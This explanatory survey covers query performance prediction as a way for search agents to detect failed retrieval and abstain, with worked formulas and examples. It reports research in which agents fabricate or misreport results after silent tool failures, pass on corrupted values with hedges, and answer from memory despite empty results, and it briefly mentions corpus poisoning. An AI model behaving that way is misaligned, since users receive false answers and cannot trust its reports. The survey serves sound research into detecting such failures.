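# Can search agents tell when retrieval has failed? Query performance prediction as a signal to abstain

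## How a search can fail an agent, and what a predictor is meant to notice

A search agent is a language model that answers questions with the help of a search tool. It decides when to search, writes its own queries, and may search several times before it answers. The tool uses a retriever, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages with a score for each. Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with retrieved passages in its prompt. In basic RAG, a program searches once, using the question as the query. Both designs depend on the passages containing the information needed to answer. When they don't, the model still receives fluent text and may well answer anyway.

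Query performance prediction (QPP) estimates how good a search result is without using human relevance judgments. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have worked on it since the early 2000s. It is appealing for search agents because no human has judged the passages returned for a query the agent has just written. If a predictor could flag bad results, the agent could try something else or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not support an answer.

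### One question through the loop

*Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) prints the full output of Search-R1, an open model trained by reinforcement learning to call a search engine, for a test question about who will take the throne after the queen dies. The model writes a line of reasoning that ends with the need to look this up, then issues the question as its query. The retriever searches a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, and the program pastes the top three passages, all from an article on the succession to the British throne, into the model's text. The model then writes that the heir apparent succeeds but that it still lacks a name, and searches again. After the second batch of passages, it correctly answers "Charles, Prince of Wales".

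Another question that went badly was "chris cornell she's going to change the world". The user wants the name of the Chris Cornell song with that lyric, which is "Can't Change Me", but Search-R1 took the lyric for a title. Its first search returned three passages of Cornell's biography. Its second query dropped Cornell's name and returned three passages from an article called "How to Change the World", partly about Florence Nightingale. Its third query, which asked who sang "She's Going to Change the World", returned an article on "Change the World", a song best known in Eric Clapton's version. The search tool never reported a problem, and the model answered "Eric Clapton".

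Commercial products run the same loop. *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs for developers, gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research, and each search can fail separately.

### Why the list is rarely empty

Retrievers come in a few types. Lexical retrieval, usually with a formula called BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers (embeddings), and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's, so a passage can rank high without sharing any words with the query. A cross-encoder is a neural network that reads the query and one passage together and scores the pair. It is slower, so it normally only re-ranks a shortlist. Tian and colleagues used one to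 reorder the top 20 passages from BM25, so a passage that BM25 ranked twenty-first could not move up.

All of these methods rank passages, so some passage comes first even if none is relevant. Elastic's documentation for its search engine Elasticsearch, *k-nearest neighbor (kNN) search*, warns that vector search always tries to return the k nearest passages, even when a filter has removed every relevant one and the rest lie far away. BM25 can return nothing if no passage shares a word with the query, but that seldom happens in a collection of millions. A web cache reports a miss when it lacks the requested page. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a semantic search instead returns its top k passages even when the answer lies outside the index. To the agent, a failed search looks exactly like a successful one, as Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran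 (2026) write in *Search Engines Never Say No*.

Elastic offers a partial remedy by letting users set a minimum similarity. In its worked example, only one image passes the filter, but the search returns nothing because that image is at a distance of 41.4 from the query and the limit is 36. Such a cut-off is a crude predictor of failure. It works to the extent that the same distance separates useful from useless results on every query, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

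### Five kinds of failure

Here, sufficient evidence means passages from which a careful reader could derive the complete answer. A search can fail to return sufficient evidence in several ways, which call for different responses.

The tool may break or return nothing, which is sometimes easy to detect. According to Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic's search tool returns an error code when it hits a rate limit, although the request as a whole still counts as a success, and an empty list with no error when a search matches nothing. But an empty list is ambiguous. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents. The value "vp" returned 28,417 records and "vice_president" returned none, with the same success code both times. An agent that used the longer term could easily conclude that no such people exist. Most of the researchers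 work for Monid, which sells access to many such services through one account.

Partial results are worse, because nothing about them looks odd. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (Gopalan, Singh and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". Whether an agent reports a failure seems to depend heavily on whether the tool signals it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that a Gemini model reported failures honestly when the tool returned an error status, but much less reliably when the status was "ok" and the value was unusable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes the same split between hard denials and partial data. A retriever can't detect that its passages are useless, so most search failures come without an error signal,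 and these are the failures for which a predictor might be worth having.

The retrieved passages may be off topic, like the ones on Florence Nightingale, or on topic but missing the answer. Cornell's biography was about the right man and mentioned several of his songs, but it did not identify the one with the lyric.

An answer may also need several passages, one of which is missing. Chen and colleagues use the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth, 1969. Swap the second for a passage about an award the film won in 2019, and every remaining passage still concerns the film while the answer is gone. Scoring the passages one at a time will not reveal this, since each looks relevant. (The replacement even contains a year.)

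Off-topic passages, on-topic passages without the answer and a broken chain are all forms of missing evidence, because the passages do not contain what the answer requires, even if they look relevant. Misleading evidence, by contrast, supports a wrong answer. The Clapton passage was accurate, but it answered a question about another song. A passage containing a false statement would also support a wrong answer, whether someone wrote it in error or planted it for the retriever to find (an attack known as corpus poisoning).

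The Cornell transcript also shows why misleading evidence is hard to catch. Tian and colleagues recorded the similarity score of the top passage for each of the three searches: 0.837 for the biography, 0.787 for the off-topic passages and 0.851 for the Clapton article. The score fell when the results went off topic, but it was highest for the search that produced the wrong answer. On a question about Villanova's last basketball championship, which the model answered correctly, the two searches scored 0.926 and 0.927. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore have flagged all three Cornell searches, but a rule based on whether the score rose from one search to the next would have accepted the Clapton article. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so no general cut-off follows from them.

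Bias in the retriever is one reason a misleading passage can rank high. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers and found that they favour passages naming the answer the retriever scores as likely, even when the passage states the wrong relation. For example, a query about someone's birthplace could bring up a passage saying that the person died in the expected city.

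### Predictors before, during and after

QPP methods differ in the information they use. A pre-retrieval predictor uses only the query and statistics of the corpus, such as how rare the query's words are, so it gives the same value for every retriever. It might flag "She's Going to Change the World" as vague because the words are so common, but it has little chance of detecting that a particular fact is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues made questions unanswerable by deleting about 30 passages per question from an index of 21 million, and deleting so few barely changes most word statistics.

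A post-retrieval predictor also uses the scores, embeddings or text of the returned results. The top score in the Cornell example is about the simplest such predictor. Others measure how spread out the scores are or how similar the top passages are to one another.

A post-generation predictor also uses the answer the model has produced. It might use the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true, sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning, or test whether the passages support the answer. One drawback is that the system must generate an answer before it can decide whether to give one. Another is that the signal mixes evidence from the passages with the model's memory. A model that learned Bong's year of birth in training may be just as confident without the passage as with it. Chen and colleagues argue on these grounds that sufficiency depends on the question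 and the passages, not on which model reads them. That seems right if the aim is to judge the search. If the aim is to predict whether the user will get a correct answer, the model's memory matters too, and a post-generation predictor provides information about it that the other predictors lack.

### What an agent can do with a warning

The agent can search again after off-topic results or a broken chain, since a better query may find what the last one missed. The new query has to be different, because a retriever returns the same list when it gets the same query over the same collection. With a limit of three searches, Search-R1 issued identical queries within the same question in 262 of the 3,610 cases that Tian and colleagues ran.

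The agent can change its source, for instance by moving from a private index to the live web. If the index does not contain the answer, rewording the query will not help, and the agent can only switch sources or abstain. Switching is also more promising when a passage is misleading, since a second search of the same collection may return the same passage.

An agent warned that a search may have failed can answer with a caveat. Sethi and colleagues call such answers hedged. In their example, the model repeats a corrupted bank balance while warning that it may be corrupted. The doubtful value still reaches the user, who may ignore the warning. Abstaining avoids that risk but loses an answer whenever the warning was false. Developers have to build the system so that a warning changes what the agent reads or does, and some models answer from memory even when the tool reports that it found nothing.

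### Two ways of scoring a predictor

Researchers have mostly scored predictors by how well their predictions correlate with the measured quality of the results across a set of queries. Pearson's r measures how closely the two quantities follow a straight line (their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations). Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's τ is the share of query pairs the predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. All three run from −1 to 1, and a predictor with no relation to quality scores around 0.

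The alternative is to label each search a failure or a success and measure how well the predictor separates them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A predictor can correlate well with retrieval quality and still be useless for detecting failures. If 90 of 100 searches succeed to varying degrees and 10 fail outright, a predictor might rank the 90 successes perfectly but scatter the 10 failures evenly among them. Of the 4,950 pairs of searches, 4,005 are pairs of successes, all in the right order, and the pairs of a success with a failure cancel out. Kendall's τ would be an excellent 0.81, but the AUROC for telling failures from successes would be 0.5, no better than chance.

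A fairly high AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over every threshold, while a working system uses only one. Suppose predictor A gives half of the failures a stronger warning than any success, but does no better than chance at separating the other half from successes. Predictor B gives every failure a stronger warning than three quarters of the successes, but a weaker one than the remaining quarter. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the system may refuse at most 5% of successful searches, A catches at least half of the failures and B catches none. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore fix the share of false refusals and then count the failures caught. With a target of at most 5%, their predictor, which used only BM25 scores, flagged 16% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in another.

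Chen and colleagues also warn against pooling unrelated questions. If most failures concern obscure films, a predictor that only detects obscurity will get a good pooled AUROC, even if it cannot detect whether the passages for a given film include the director's birth year. They therefore compare sufficient and insufficient evidence only within versions of the same example.

A search can fail even when the agent answers correctly. After Chandradevan and colleagues removed the evidence, two recent Claude models still answered 37% of the questions correctly from memory. A predictor that flags the searches for those questions has correctly detected failed retrieval, but it will be marked wrong if the researcher labels failure by whether the answer was correct.

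Failures may be rare. Suppose one search in twenty fails, and a predictor catches half of the failures while refusing 5% of good searches. In 1,000 searches, it would catch 25 of the 50 failures, but it would also stop about 48 searches that had worked.

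## The predictors and the assumption behind each

A predictor turns a query, usually with its results, into one number. By convention, a higher number means a better search, but few of these numbers have a fixed meaning, so a developer who wants a warning has to choose a threshold by testing the predictor on searches that someone has already judged. Many of the formulas date from when retrievers matched words and people read the results. Each predictor works only as well as its underlying assumption holds, and some of those assumptions fit dense retrievers or search agents badly.

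### Word statistics before the search

The oldest idea is that rare words make good queries. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, give the inverse document frequency (IDF) of a word w as

IDF(w) = log₁₀(N / n(w))

where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n(w) is the number that contain w. The predictor is the average over the query's words. Suppose that 1,000 passages out of a million contain "Cornell" and 100,000 contain "change". Their IDFs are 3 and 1, so the query "Cornell change" averages 2, and an agent that drops the singer's name is left with 1. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) also uses the maximum, the standard deviation and the sum of the IDFs. The sum goes up with almost every extra word, so it favours long queries whether or not the extra words help.

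SCQ, the similarity between collection and query, starts from a different assumption: a query that resembles the corpus should find more material there. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe it as the sum of the query words' tf-idf weights, which reward a word for occurring often and for being rare across documents. The usual formula is

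SCQ(q) = Σ (1 + ln f(w)) · ln(1 + N / n(w))

where f(w) is the number of times w occurs in the whole corpus and the sum runs over the query's words. The two parts pull against each other. In a corpus of a million passages, a word that occurs once in each of 10 passages gets a weight of 38. A word with 3,000 occurrences in 1,000 passages gets 62, and a word with 300,000 occurrences in 100,000 passages gets 33. IDF would rank the first of these words highest, while SCQ prefers the one in the middle, which is specific but still has plenty written about it.

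VAR measures how unevenly query words are distributed across the corpus. It computes the variance of each query word's tf-idf weights over the documents that contain the word, then averages these variances over the query. A word like "guitar" may appear once in a biography and forty times in an article about guitars, so its weights vary a lot and help a retriever distinguish the two documents. A word that appears about equally often in every document provides little help.

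An agent could compute all three before it spends a search. They have a looser connection with dense retrieval, which never counts words.

### Clarity

Cronen-Townsend and colleagues give the example of a user who wants articles about soccer's World Cup and searches a news collection for "World Cup". In that collection, most of the articles that frequently use those two words are about chess tournaments. The user gets many chess articles with some soccer articles among them, and no retriever could do much better with only those two words. The researchers wanted a score that would be low for mixed lists like this one, so they compared the vocabulary of the results with that of the whole corpus.

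They first estimate, for each document D that contains a query word, the probability P(D|Q) that the query Q belongs to it. The estimate depends on how often the document uses the query's words, with 60% of the weight on the document's own word frequencies and 40% on the corpus's, so that a missing word doesn't force the probability to zero. They then average the documents' word frequencies, using those probabilities as weights:

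P(w|Q) = Σ P(w|D) · P(D|Q)

Researchers of that period called such a distribution a language model, although it is just a table of word probabilities. Clarity is the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) between this table and the same table for the corpus C:

clarity(Q) = Σ P(w|Q) · log₂[P(w|Q) / P(w|C)]

The score is measured in bits and is zero when words occur in the retrieved documents in the same proportions as in the corpus. A long query about changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits. The largest contribution, 0.416 bits, came from "bank", a word that was not in the query but was far more common in the matching documents than elsewhere. The query "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37 bits, and its largest contributor, "adjust", added 0.015. Ambiguity lowers the score too. "Railroad train dog", which mixes two senses of "train", scored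 far below both "obedience train dog" and "railroad train caboose".

So clarity measures whether the results share a subject, even if it is the wrong one. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this. One of their topics was the financial health of MCI, a telephone company, and one of the test queries for it was "Multiport Communications Interface", apparently because a program had expanded the initials wrongly. The query was specific and scored high on clarity, but it retrieved nothing relevant. The researchers don't count this as a fault in their method, because the query expresses a coherent need, even though it isn't this user's need. But for an agent that writes its own queries, this is one of the failures that matter most. Search-R1 made the same kind of mistake when it turned a lyric into the title of an Eric Clapton song.

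### Scores, and two invented lists

A larger family of predictors uses the retriever's scores for its results. The top k scores are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₖ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Several of the formulas also use a corpus score c, which is the score the query would get against the entire corpus treated as one document. This score measures how well the query matches average text.

MaxScore is s₁. The assumption is that a retriever gives a high score when it has found a good match. *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (Vlachou and Macdonald, 2023) notes that researchers seldom use MaxScore without normalisation, because BM25 scores depend on query length.

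Weighted information gain (WIG) deals with that by subtracting a baseline. Zhou and Croft, in *Query Performance Prediction in Web Search Environments*, ask how much better the retrieved documents explain the query than average text does:

WIG = (1/k) Σ Σ λ(f) · log[P(f|D) / P(f|C)]

The outer sum runs over the top k documents D. The inner sum runs over the query's features f, which are single words and groups of two or more words close together. Each single word gets a weight λ of 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of single words, and each group gets 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of groups, so that a long query doesn't score higher just because of its length. Later work usually uses the retriever's own scores instead, which makes WIG the average score minus the corpus score, μ − c. When users were looking for one particular page, Zhou and Croft set k to 1, which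 makes this simpler WIG equal to MaxScore minus the corpus score.

Normalised query commitment (NQC) uses the spread of the scores instead of their height:

NQC = σ / |c|

The idea comes from Shtok, Kurland and colleagues, in *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*. Query drift is their term for results dominated by topics unrelated to the query. They argue that, for retrievers that match surface features such as words, a wide spread of scores goes with little drift. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) states the opposite, that good queries produce lower variance. A warning based on that claim would flag the wrong searches.

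Score magnitude and variance (SMV) combines height and spread. Its usual form is

SMV = (1/k) Σ sᵢ · |ln(sᵢ / μ)| / |c|

When the scores are close together, sᵢ · |ln(sᵢ / μ)| is almost equal to the distance between sᵢ and the mean μ, so SMV often behaves much like NQC with the average distance from the mean in place of the standard deviation.

In an invented example, list A has scores of 18, 15, 9, 8 and 7, and list B, which holds nothing relevant, has scores of 8.2, 8.0, 7.9, 7.8 and 7.6. Both have a corpus score of 6. List A has a mean of 11.4, and its squared distances from the mean add up to 93.2. Dividing that sum by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.32, and dividing the standard deviation by the corpus score gives an NQC of 0.72. List B has a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so its NQC is 0.03. The table adds two more lists to help tell the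 predictors apart.

| Predictor | List A | List B | List B, every query word typed twice | List C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxScore | 18 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| WIG | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| NQC | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SMV | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A flat list suggests failed retrieval because BM25 adds up a contribution for each query word that a passage contains. A passage that concerns the question tends to contain several of the words, including the rare ones, so it scores well above the rest. When no such passage exists, the top passages share the same one or two common words with the query and differ mainly in length and repetition. There are usually many of these, with similar scores. In list B the fifth passage scores nearly as high as the first, and the sixth would probably have scored nearly as high as the fifth. List B's best score is also only 2.2 above the corpus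 score, compared with 12 for list A.

All four predictors separate A from B, but the lists were made to be separable. In the third column, a harder case, every word of the query is typed twice. Common versions of BM25 count a repeated query word twice, so this doubles every score, including the corpus score, without changing the results. MaxScore doubles to 16.4, close to list A's 18, and WIG also doubles, while NQC and SMV do not change. Dividing WIG by the square root of the query's length, as in the original weighting, would remove only part of its increase.

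List C has scores of 18.2, 18.0, 17.9, 17.8 and 17.6, again with a corpus score of 6. It could come from an easy question about a famous event, with five passages that all give the answer. WIG and MaxScore can distinguish it from list B, but NQC and SMV can't, because the two lists are equally flat. A system that relied on NQC alone might therefore abstain on some of its easiest questions, at least with a small k. A longer list would normally include weaker passages, which would restore the spread. In their Search-R1 study, Tian and colleagues computed NQC over the top 100 results, even though the model read only three.

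The scores in list A don't show that the passages at 18 and 15 are right, either. A page about the wrong song can stand out from the rest because its title matches the query. The predictors would then rate the search as good, which is correct in a sense, since the retriever did find a page that matches the query.

Several variants are designed to choose the cut-off better. One takes the largest standard deviation over all the prefixes of the list (the top two, the top three and so on). For list A, that is the standard deviation of the whole list, 4.32. Another includes only scores of at least half the top score. That leaves 18, 15 and 9 in list A, with a standard deviation of 3.74, and all five scores in list B. Robust standard deviation, which Vlachou and Macdonald used in their tests, draws many random samples from the list and combines their standard deviations, so that one unusual score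 has less effect.

### When the scores come from a neural network

These formulas don't suit dense retrievers well. Dense retrievers have no natural corpus score, because nobody embeds an entire corpus as one document, and their scores tend to fall within a narrow range. The top scores of the three Cornell searches were close together, even though the results were about quite different things. *RAQG-QPP* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives these bounded scores as a reason why spread-based predictors work less well for neural rankers.

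*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) argues that the bigger problem is relying on the height of the score at all. Toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex let through passages whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, which treats the score as a measure of confidence. But dense retrievers learn to recognise closeness in meaning, and a passage that is very close to a question may still break one of its conditions, for instance by describing the right event in the wrong year. The paper gives the example of two queries that both have a top score of 0.85. The lower-ranked scores drop sharply for one query and stay flat for the other.

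Holdcroft and colleagues replace the corpus score in NQC with the average absolute score of the top results. The values for lists A and B become 0.38 and 0.03, so A still scores well above B. They also test two simpler measures. The score gap, s₁ − sₖ, is 11 for A and 0.6 for B. A linear version of SMV multiplies the top score by the standard deviation, which gives 77.7 and 1.6. Both measures use only numbers that the retriever has already produced, so they require no additional model calls.

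All of these predictors depend on the same assumption as NQC, that a relevant passage scores clearly higher than the rest. The assumption is plausible for dense retrieval, but less so than for BM25, because the argument about matching rare words no longer applies. It seems weakest for cross-encoders. Tian and colleagues report that the score distribution of MonoT5, the cross-encoder they used to rerank BM25 results, does not fit the assumptions behind NQC.

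### Embeddings and coherence

Embeddings make it possible to compare the passages with one another as well as with the query. The usual assumption is that good results resemble each other. Passages can be irrelevant in many different ways, so a failed retrieval should return a more varied list.

One early version, spatial autocorrelation, tests whether similar passages get similar scores. In Vlachou and Macdonald's description, a square table, W, holds the similarity of every pair of passages. Multiplying W by the list of scores gives each passage a second score that depends mostly on the scores of the passages it resembles. The predictor is the correlation between the original and second scores. If two nearly identical passages have very different scores, the correlation falls, which counts as a bad sign. Other versions treat the passages as a network, with a link between any two whose similarity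 is above average. The density of the network is the number of links divided by the number of possible links.

These methods originally used word counts. Vlachou and Macdonald substituted the dense retriever's own embeddings and then looked at a picture of W for the best and the worst query in a test set. For the best query the passages near the top resembled each other more than those near the bottom did. For the worst, that pattern was much weaker. They turned the observation into a predictor, pairRatio, which divides the average similarity among the top passages by the average similarity among the bottom ones. A-pairRatio (or A-Pair-Ratio, in later papers) first adjusts each entry of the table for how well the two passages match the query:

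Aᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ · sim(dᵢ, q) · sim(dⱼ, q)

Suppose the top five passages have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another and the bottom five 0.6. The plain ratio is 1.5. If each top passage has a similarity of 0.85 to the query and each bottom one 0.75, multiplying each pair's similarity by both passages' similarities to the query changes the averages to 0.65 and 0.34 and raises the ratio to 1.93.

Two queries are too few to support a general rule, though the researchers later tested it on others. The ratio also has a weakness like NQC's. If a subject has a hundred good passages, the bottom of the list is as coherent as the top, so the ratio is close to 1, as it would be for a hundred uniformly irrelevant passages. The depth of the list matters too; Tian and colleagues compared the first five and last five of the top 50 results.

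They also used a predictor that they call Dense-QPP. It draws the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the query and the top few passages, with its sides parallel to the axes, and computes the box's volume. For each dimension h, the length of the side is the largest coordinate minus the smallest:

l(h) = max(h) − min(h), volume = l(1) · l(2) · … · l(m)

where m is the number of dimensions. A small box means that the passages agree with one another and with the query. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and multiplying hundreds of small numbers gives a result too tiny for a computer to handle well, so implementations add up the logarithms instead. In two dimensions, a query at (0.2, 0.5) with passages at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.6) needs a box of 0.1 by 0.2, with an area of 0.02. If the second passage moves to (0.8, 0.6), the area grows to 0.12. A single stray passage can therefore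 make a list look bad even when the other passages are sufficient. On the other hand, because the box includes the query, three passages that agree with each other but lie far from the query still produce a large box. A predictor that measured only coherence would miss that.

Researchers use the name "Dense-QPP" for two different methods, so a result reported for Dense-QPP may belong to either. Tian and colleagues use it for the box method, which they credit to *A Geometric Framework for Query Performance Prediction in Conversational Search* (Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues, 2023). Other researchers use it for the method proposed in *Noisy Perturbations for Estimating Query Difficulty in Dense Retrievers* (Arabzadeh, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, 2023), which adds noise to the query.

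Newer predictors use other geometric measures. *Breaking Flat* (2026) lists one that measures the diameter of the set of top passages, where a smaller diameter again predicts better retrieval. In *Projection-Displacement-Based Query Performance Prediction for Embedded Space of Dense Retrievers*, Faggioli and Ferro (2025) assume that the top results are relevant, project the embeddings onto the subspace those results define, and treat small changes in the retrieval scores as a sign of coherence. This would work well when the results are a mixture of off-topic passages, but it gives no warning for the three passages of Chris Cornell's biography, which agreed with each other and lacked the answer.

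### Comparing one list with another

Another way to judge a list is to produce a second one and see whether they agree. The usual measure of agreement is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the lists:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · (O(d) / d)

Here O(d) is the number of items in the top d of both lists, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. For example, if the original list is a, b, c and the second is c, a, d, they share no items at depth 1, one at depth 2 and two at depth 3, so the fractions O(d)/d are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. With p at 0.5, the RBO is 0.21. Identical lists would score 0.875 at this depth, and closer to 1 as the lists got longer.

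For the predictor they call REF, Dado and colleagues get the second list from a better ranker, a cross-encoder that reranks the top 100 passages. They then compute the RBO between the original order and the new one. The assumption is that a retriever has probably done well if its ranking agrees with a stronger model's. Low agreement is harder to interpret. The search may have failed, with all the passages so weak that their order is arbitrary. Or the retriever may have placed a good passage at rank 60, in which case the reranked list is fine and the agent should read it. A developer who has already run the cross-encoder could also look at its top score, which seems a more direct sign of whether any passage is good.

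Zhou and Croft's query feedback tests whether the query can be recovered from its results. It picks the 20 words that most distinguish the retrieved documents from the corpus, searches again with those words, and counts how many documents appear near the top of both lists. For "prostate cancer treatments", a query that worked well, the top five words were "prostate", "cancer", "treatment", "men" and "therapy". For "cruise ship damage sea life", which worked badly, they were "cruise", "ship", "vessel", "sea" and "passenger". "Damage" was missing from the top five, and the results were evidently about cruises. An agent's developer could use this idea without the formula by checking which parts of a query are missing from the results.

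Zhou and Croft also proposed a test for searches with one right page. It makes small random changes to the retrieved documents, ranks them again, and repeats this 100,000 times. The predictor is the share of trials in which the top-ranked document stays first.

Disturbing the query instead of the documents is now the more common approach. The assumption is that a good query returns much the same results after a small change, because it picks out a distinct group of documents. Saleminezhad, Arabzadeh and colleagues, in *Robust Query Performance Prediction for Dense Retrievers via Adaptive Disturbance Generation*, give the example of changing "who is president of the united states" to "president of the US". Another of their examples swaps "oldest" for "youngest" in a question about the age at which someone can have a baby, which changes the answer. A retriever that returned the same list for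 both versions would be stable only because it had ignored the important word, so an agent that needs one particular fact ought to treat that kind of stability as a warning.

With a dense retriever, a predictor can disturb the query's embedding instead of changing its words. Arabzadeh and colleagues add random noise to the embedding, search again and compare the two result lists. They repeat this 30 times and average, since a single random draw can give an unusual result. Saleminezhad and colleagues object that the repeated trials take a lot of computation and that the predictions are still unstable because the noise is random. The earlier method also disturbs every query by the same amount, while theirs sets the amount for each query from a network of similarities around its embedding. It then takes the RBO between the original and disturbed results.

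A related method leaves the lists alone and averages a predictor over several wordings. If φ is a predictor such as NQC, and q′ stands for each reworded version of the query q, then

φ⁺(q) = (1 − λ) · φ(q) + λ · Σ w(q′) · φ(q′) / Σ w(q′)

where w(q′) is the RBO between the results of q and q′, and λ sets how much the rewordings count. Suppose the original query has the NQC of list B, 0.03. One rewording has an NQC of 0.05 and a weight of 0.8, and another has an NQC of 0.60 and a weight of 0.1. The weighted average for the rewordings is 0.11, and with λ at 0.5 the final prediction is 0.07.

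*RAQG-QPP* takes rewordings from a log of real Bing queries, but good ones can be hard to find. For "how are some sharks warm blooded?", the top match was "are snakes warm blooded or cold blooded", which is worded similarly but asks about a different animal. The researchers therefore use documents known to be relevant to the first matches to find more queries, which they can then give to a language model as examples for writing new ones. They also run the rewordings through BM25 even when the system under test is neural, because NQC is better suited to BM25's scores.

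A search agent already writes several queries, but they can't always serve as the rewordings. Its later queries often ask for something new, such as the birth year of a director whose name it has just learned, and averaging over those makes little sense. The formula also doesn't quite fit the agent's purpose. In the invented case above, the rewording with an NQC of 0.60 hardly affects the prediction because its results overlap so little with the original ones, but an agent that had tried both queries would have good reason to read the second list.

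### Predictors that read the passages

None of the predictors so far checks whether a passage answers the query. BERT-QPP comes closer by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on queries with human relevance judgments. The model learns to predict a measure of search quality from the text of the query and the top passage. The cross-encoder version reads the query and passage together, and the bi-encoder version embeds them separately. A successor, qppBERT-PL, reads further down the list and models how relevance changes with rank.

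Vlachou and Macdonald question the value of training BERT-QPP specifically to predict query performance. It reads only the top passage, and they conclude that it is estimating that passage's relevance. A cross-encoder trained for ranking can do the same, and in most of their comparisons MonoT5's score for the first result worked at least as well. They also object that anyone willing to run such a model could use it to improve the ranking instead. That objection is fair for a search engine with weak ranking, but it applies less to an agent whose results are already well ranked, because reordering won't help when no passage contains the answer, while a low relevance estimate might reveal that none does.

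QPP-GenRE uses a language model to label each returned passage relevant or irrelevant to the query, then computes an ordinary measure of search quality as though a person had supplied the labels. If the model marks only the second and fourth of five passages as relevant, precision (the share of relevant results) is 0.4 and reciprocal rank (one divided by the position of the first relevant result) is 0.5. The method assumes that the model judges relevance roughly as people do. Some measures also depend on how many relevant passages the retriever missed, so the model has to label results further down the ranking to estimate that number.

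The output has a natural zero, unlike that of any score-based predictor. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the predicted precision is 0, which a developer can interpret without tuning a threshold. The labels also show which passages the model accepted, so the agent can decide what to drop. However, the model must make one judgment per passage for every search, and an agent may search ten times for one answer.

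Relevant passages may still not be enough to answer the question, as the *Parasite* example showed. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) point out in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that QPP methods treat documents as independent units, whereas a model answering a question reads them together. Dado and colleagues avoid this by giving their model the question and the top passages as one text, although they train it to predict the RAG gain, the improvement over the closed-book answer. A developer could also ask the judging model instead whether the passages together contain the complete answer. That would no longer be QPP-GenRE, but it would be closer to what an agent needs.

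A predictor that reads the text can also compare the results with something other than the query. Zendel, Shtok and colleagues observe in *Information Needs, Queries, and Query Performance Prediction* that existing predictors do not account for how well a query represents the need behind it. A system serving a human searcher can do little about this because it has only the query, but an agent also has the user's original question. A model might well accept the Clapton article if it compared it with Search-R1's last query, "who sang She's Going to Change the World", but the article would look much worse against the user's question, which named Chris Cornell. The original question may be too broad for judging a later step in a chain, so the judge would need the question, the query and some account of what the agent was trying to find.

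### When a search tool returns only snippets

A developer who runs the retriever can do everything described above. Many agents instead call a commercial tool, which might return ten ranked results, each with a title, web address and short extract, but no scores or embeddings. The agent can't tell from the order alone whether retrieval has failed.

| Predictor | What it needs | With snippets only |
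|---|---|---|
| Average IDF, SCQ, VAR | Word statistics for the corpus | Approximate, using another corpus |
| Clarity, original WIG | Text of the results and corpus word counts | Approximate, using another corpus |
| MaxScore, NQC, SMV, score-based WIG | The retriever's scores | No |
| A-Pair-Ratio | Embeddings of a long list | Poor, because the list is short |
| Box volume | Embeddings of the query and a few passages | Yes, with a separate embedding model |
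| REF | The original order and a reranker | Yes, but only within the returned results |
| Query feedback, rewording | Further searches | Yes, at the price of more calls |
| Noise in the query embedding | Access to the retriever's index | No |
| BERT-QPP | Text of the query and the top result | Yes, with a model trained on other data |
| QPP-GenRE | Text of the results and a language model | Yes |

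Developers can still use the word-statistics predictors in a reduced form, by taking word counts from a copy of Wikipedia. This assumes that words rare in Wikipedia are also rare on the web, which will be false for product names and recent events. Clarity and the original WIG don't need the search engine's scores, because both calculate how well a document matches the query from the document's own words. Snippets are a poor substitute for full documents, however. If the tool selects sentences because they contain the query's words, every snippet will look like a good match.

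A developer can also compute the missing scores or embeddings with a separate model. BM25 produces no embeddings, so *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality* embedded BM25's results with E5 and computed the box volume from those embeddings. The same would work for snippets. A cross-encoder could likewise score each snippet, and the highest score would be a usable warning signal. It would be a different predictor from MaxScore, though, because the score would come from a second model reading the snippets instead of from the retriever. Computing NQC from the cross-encoder's scores is less promising because they fit NQC's assumptions badly.

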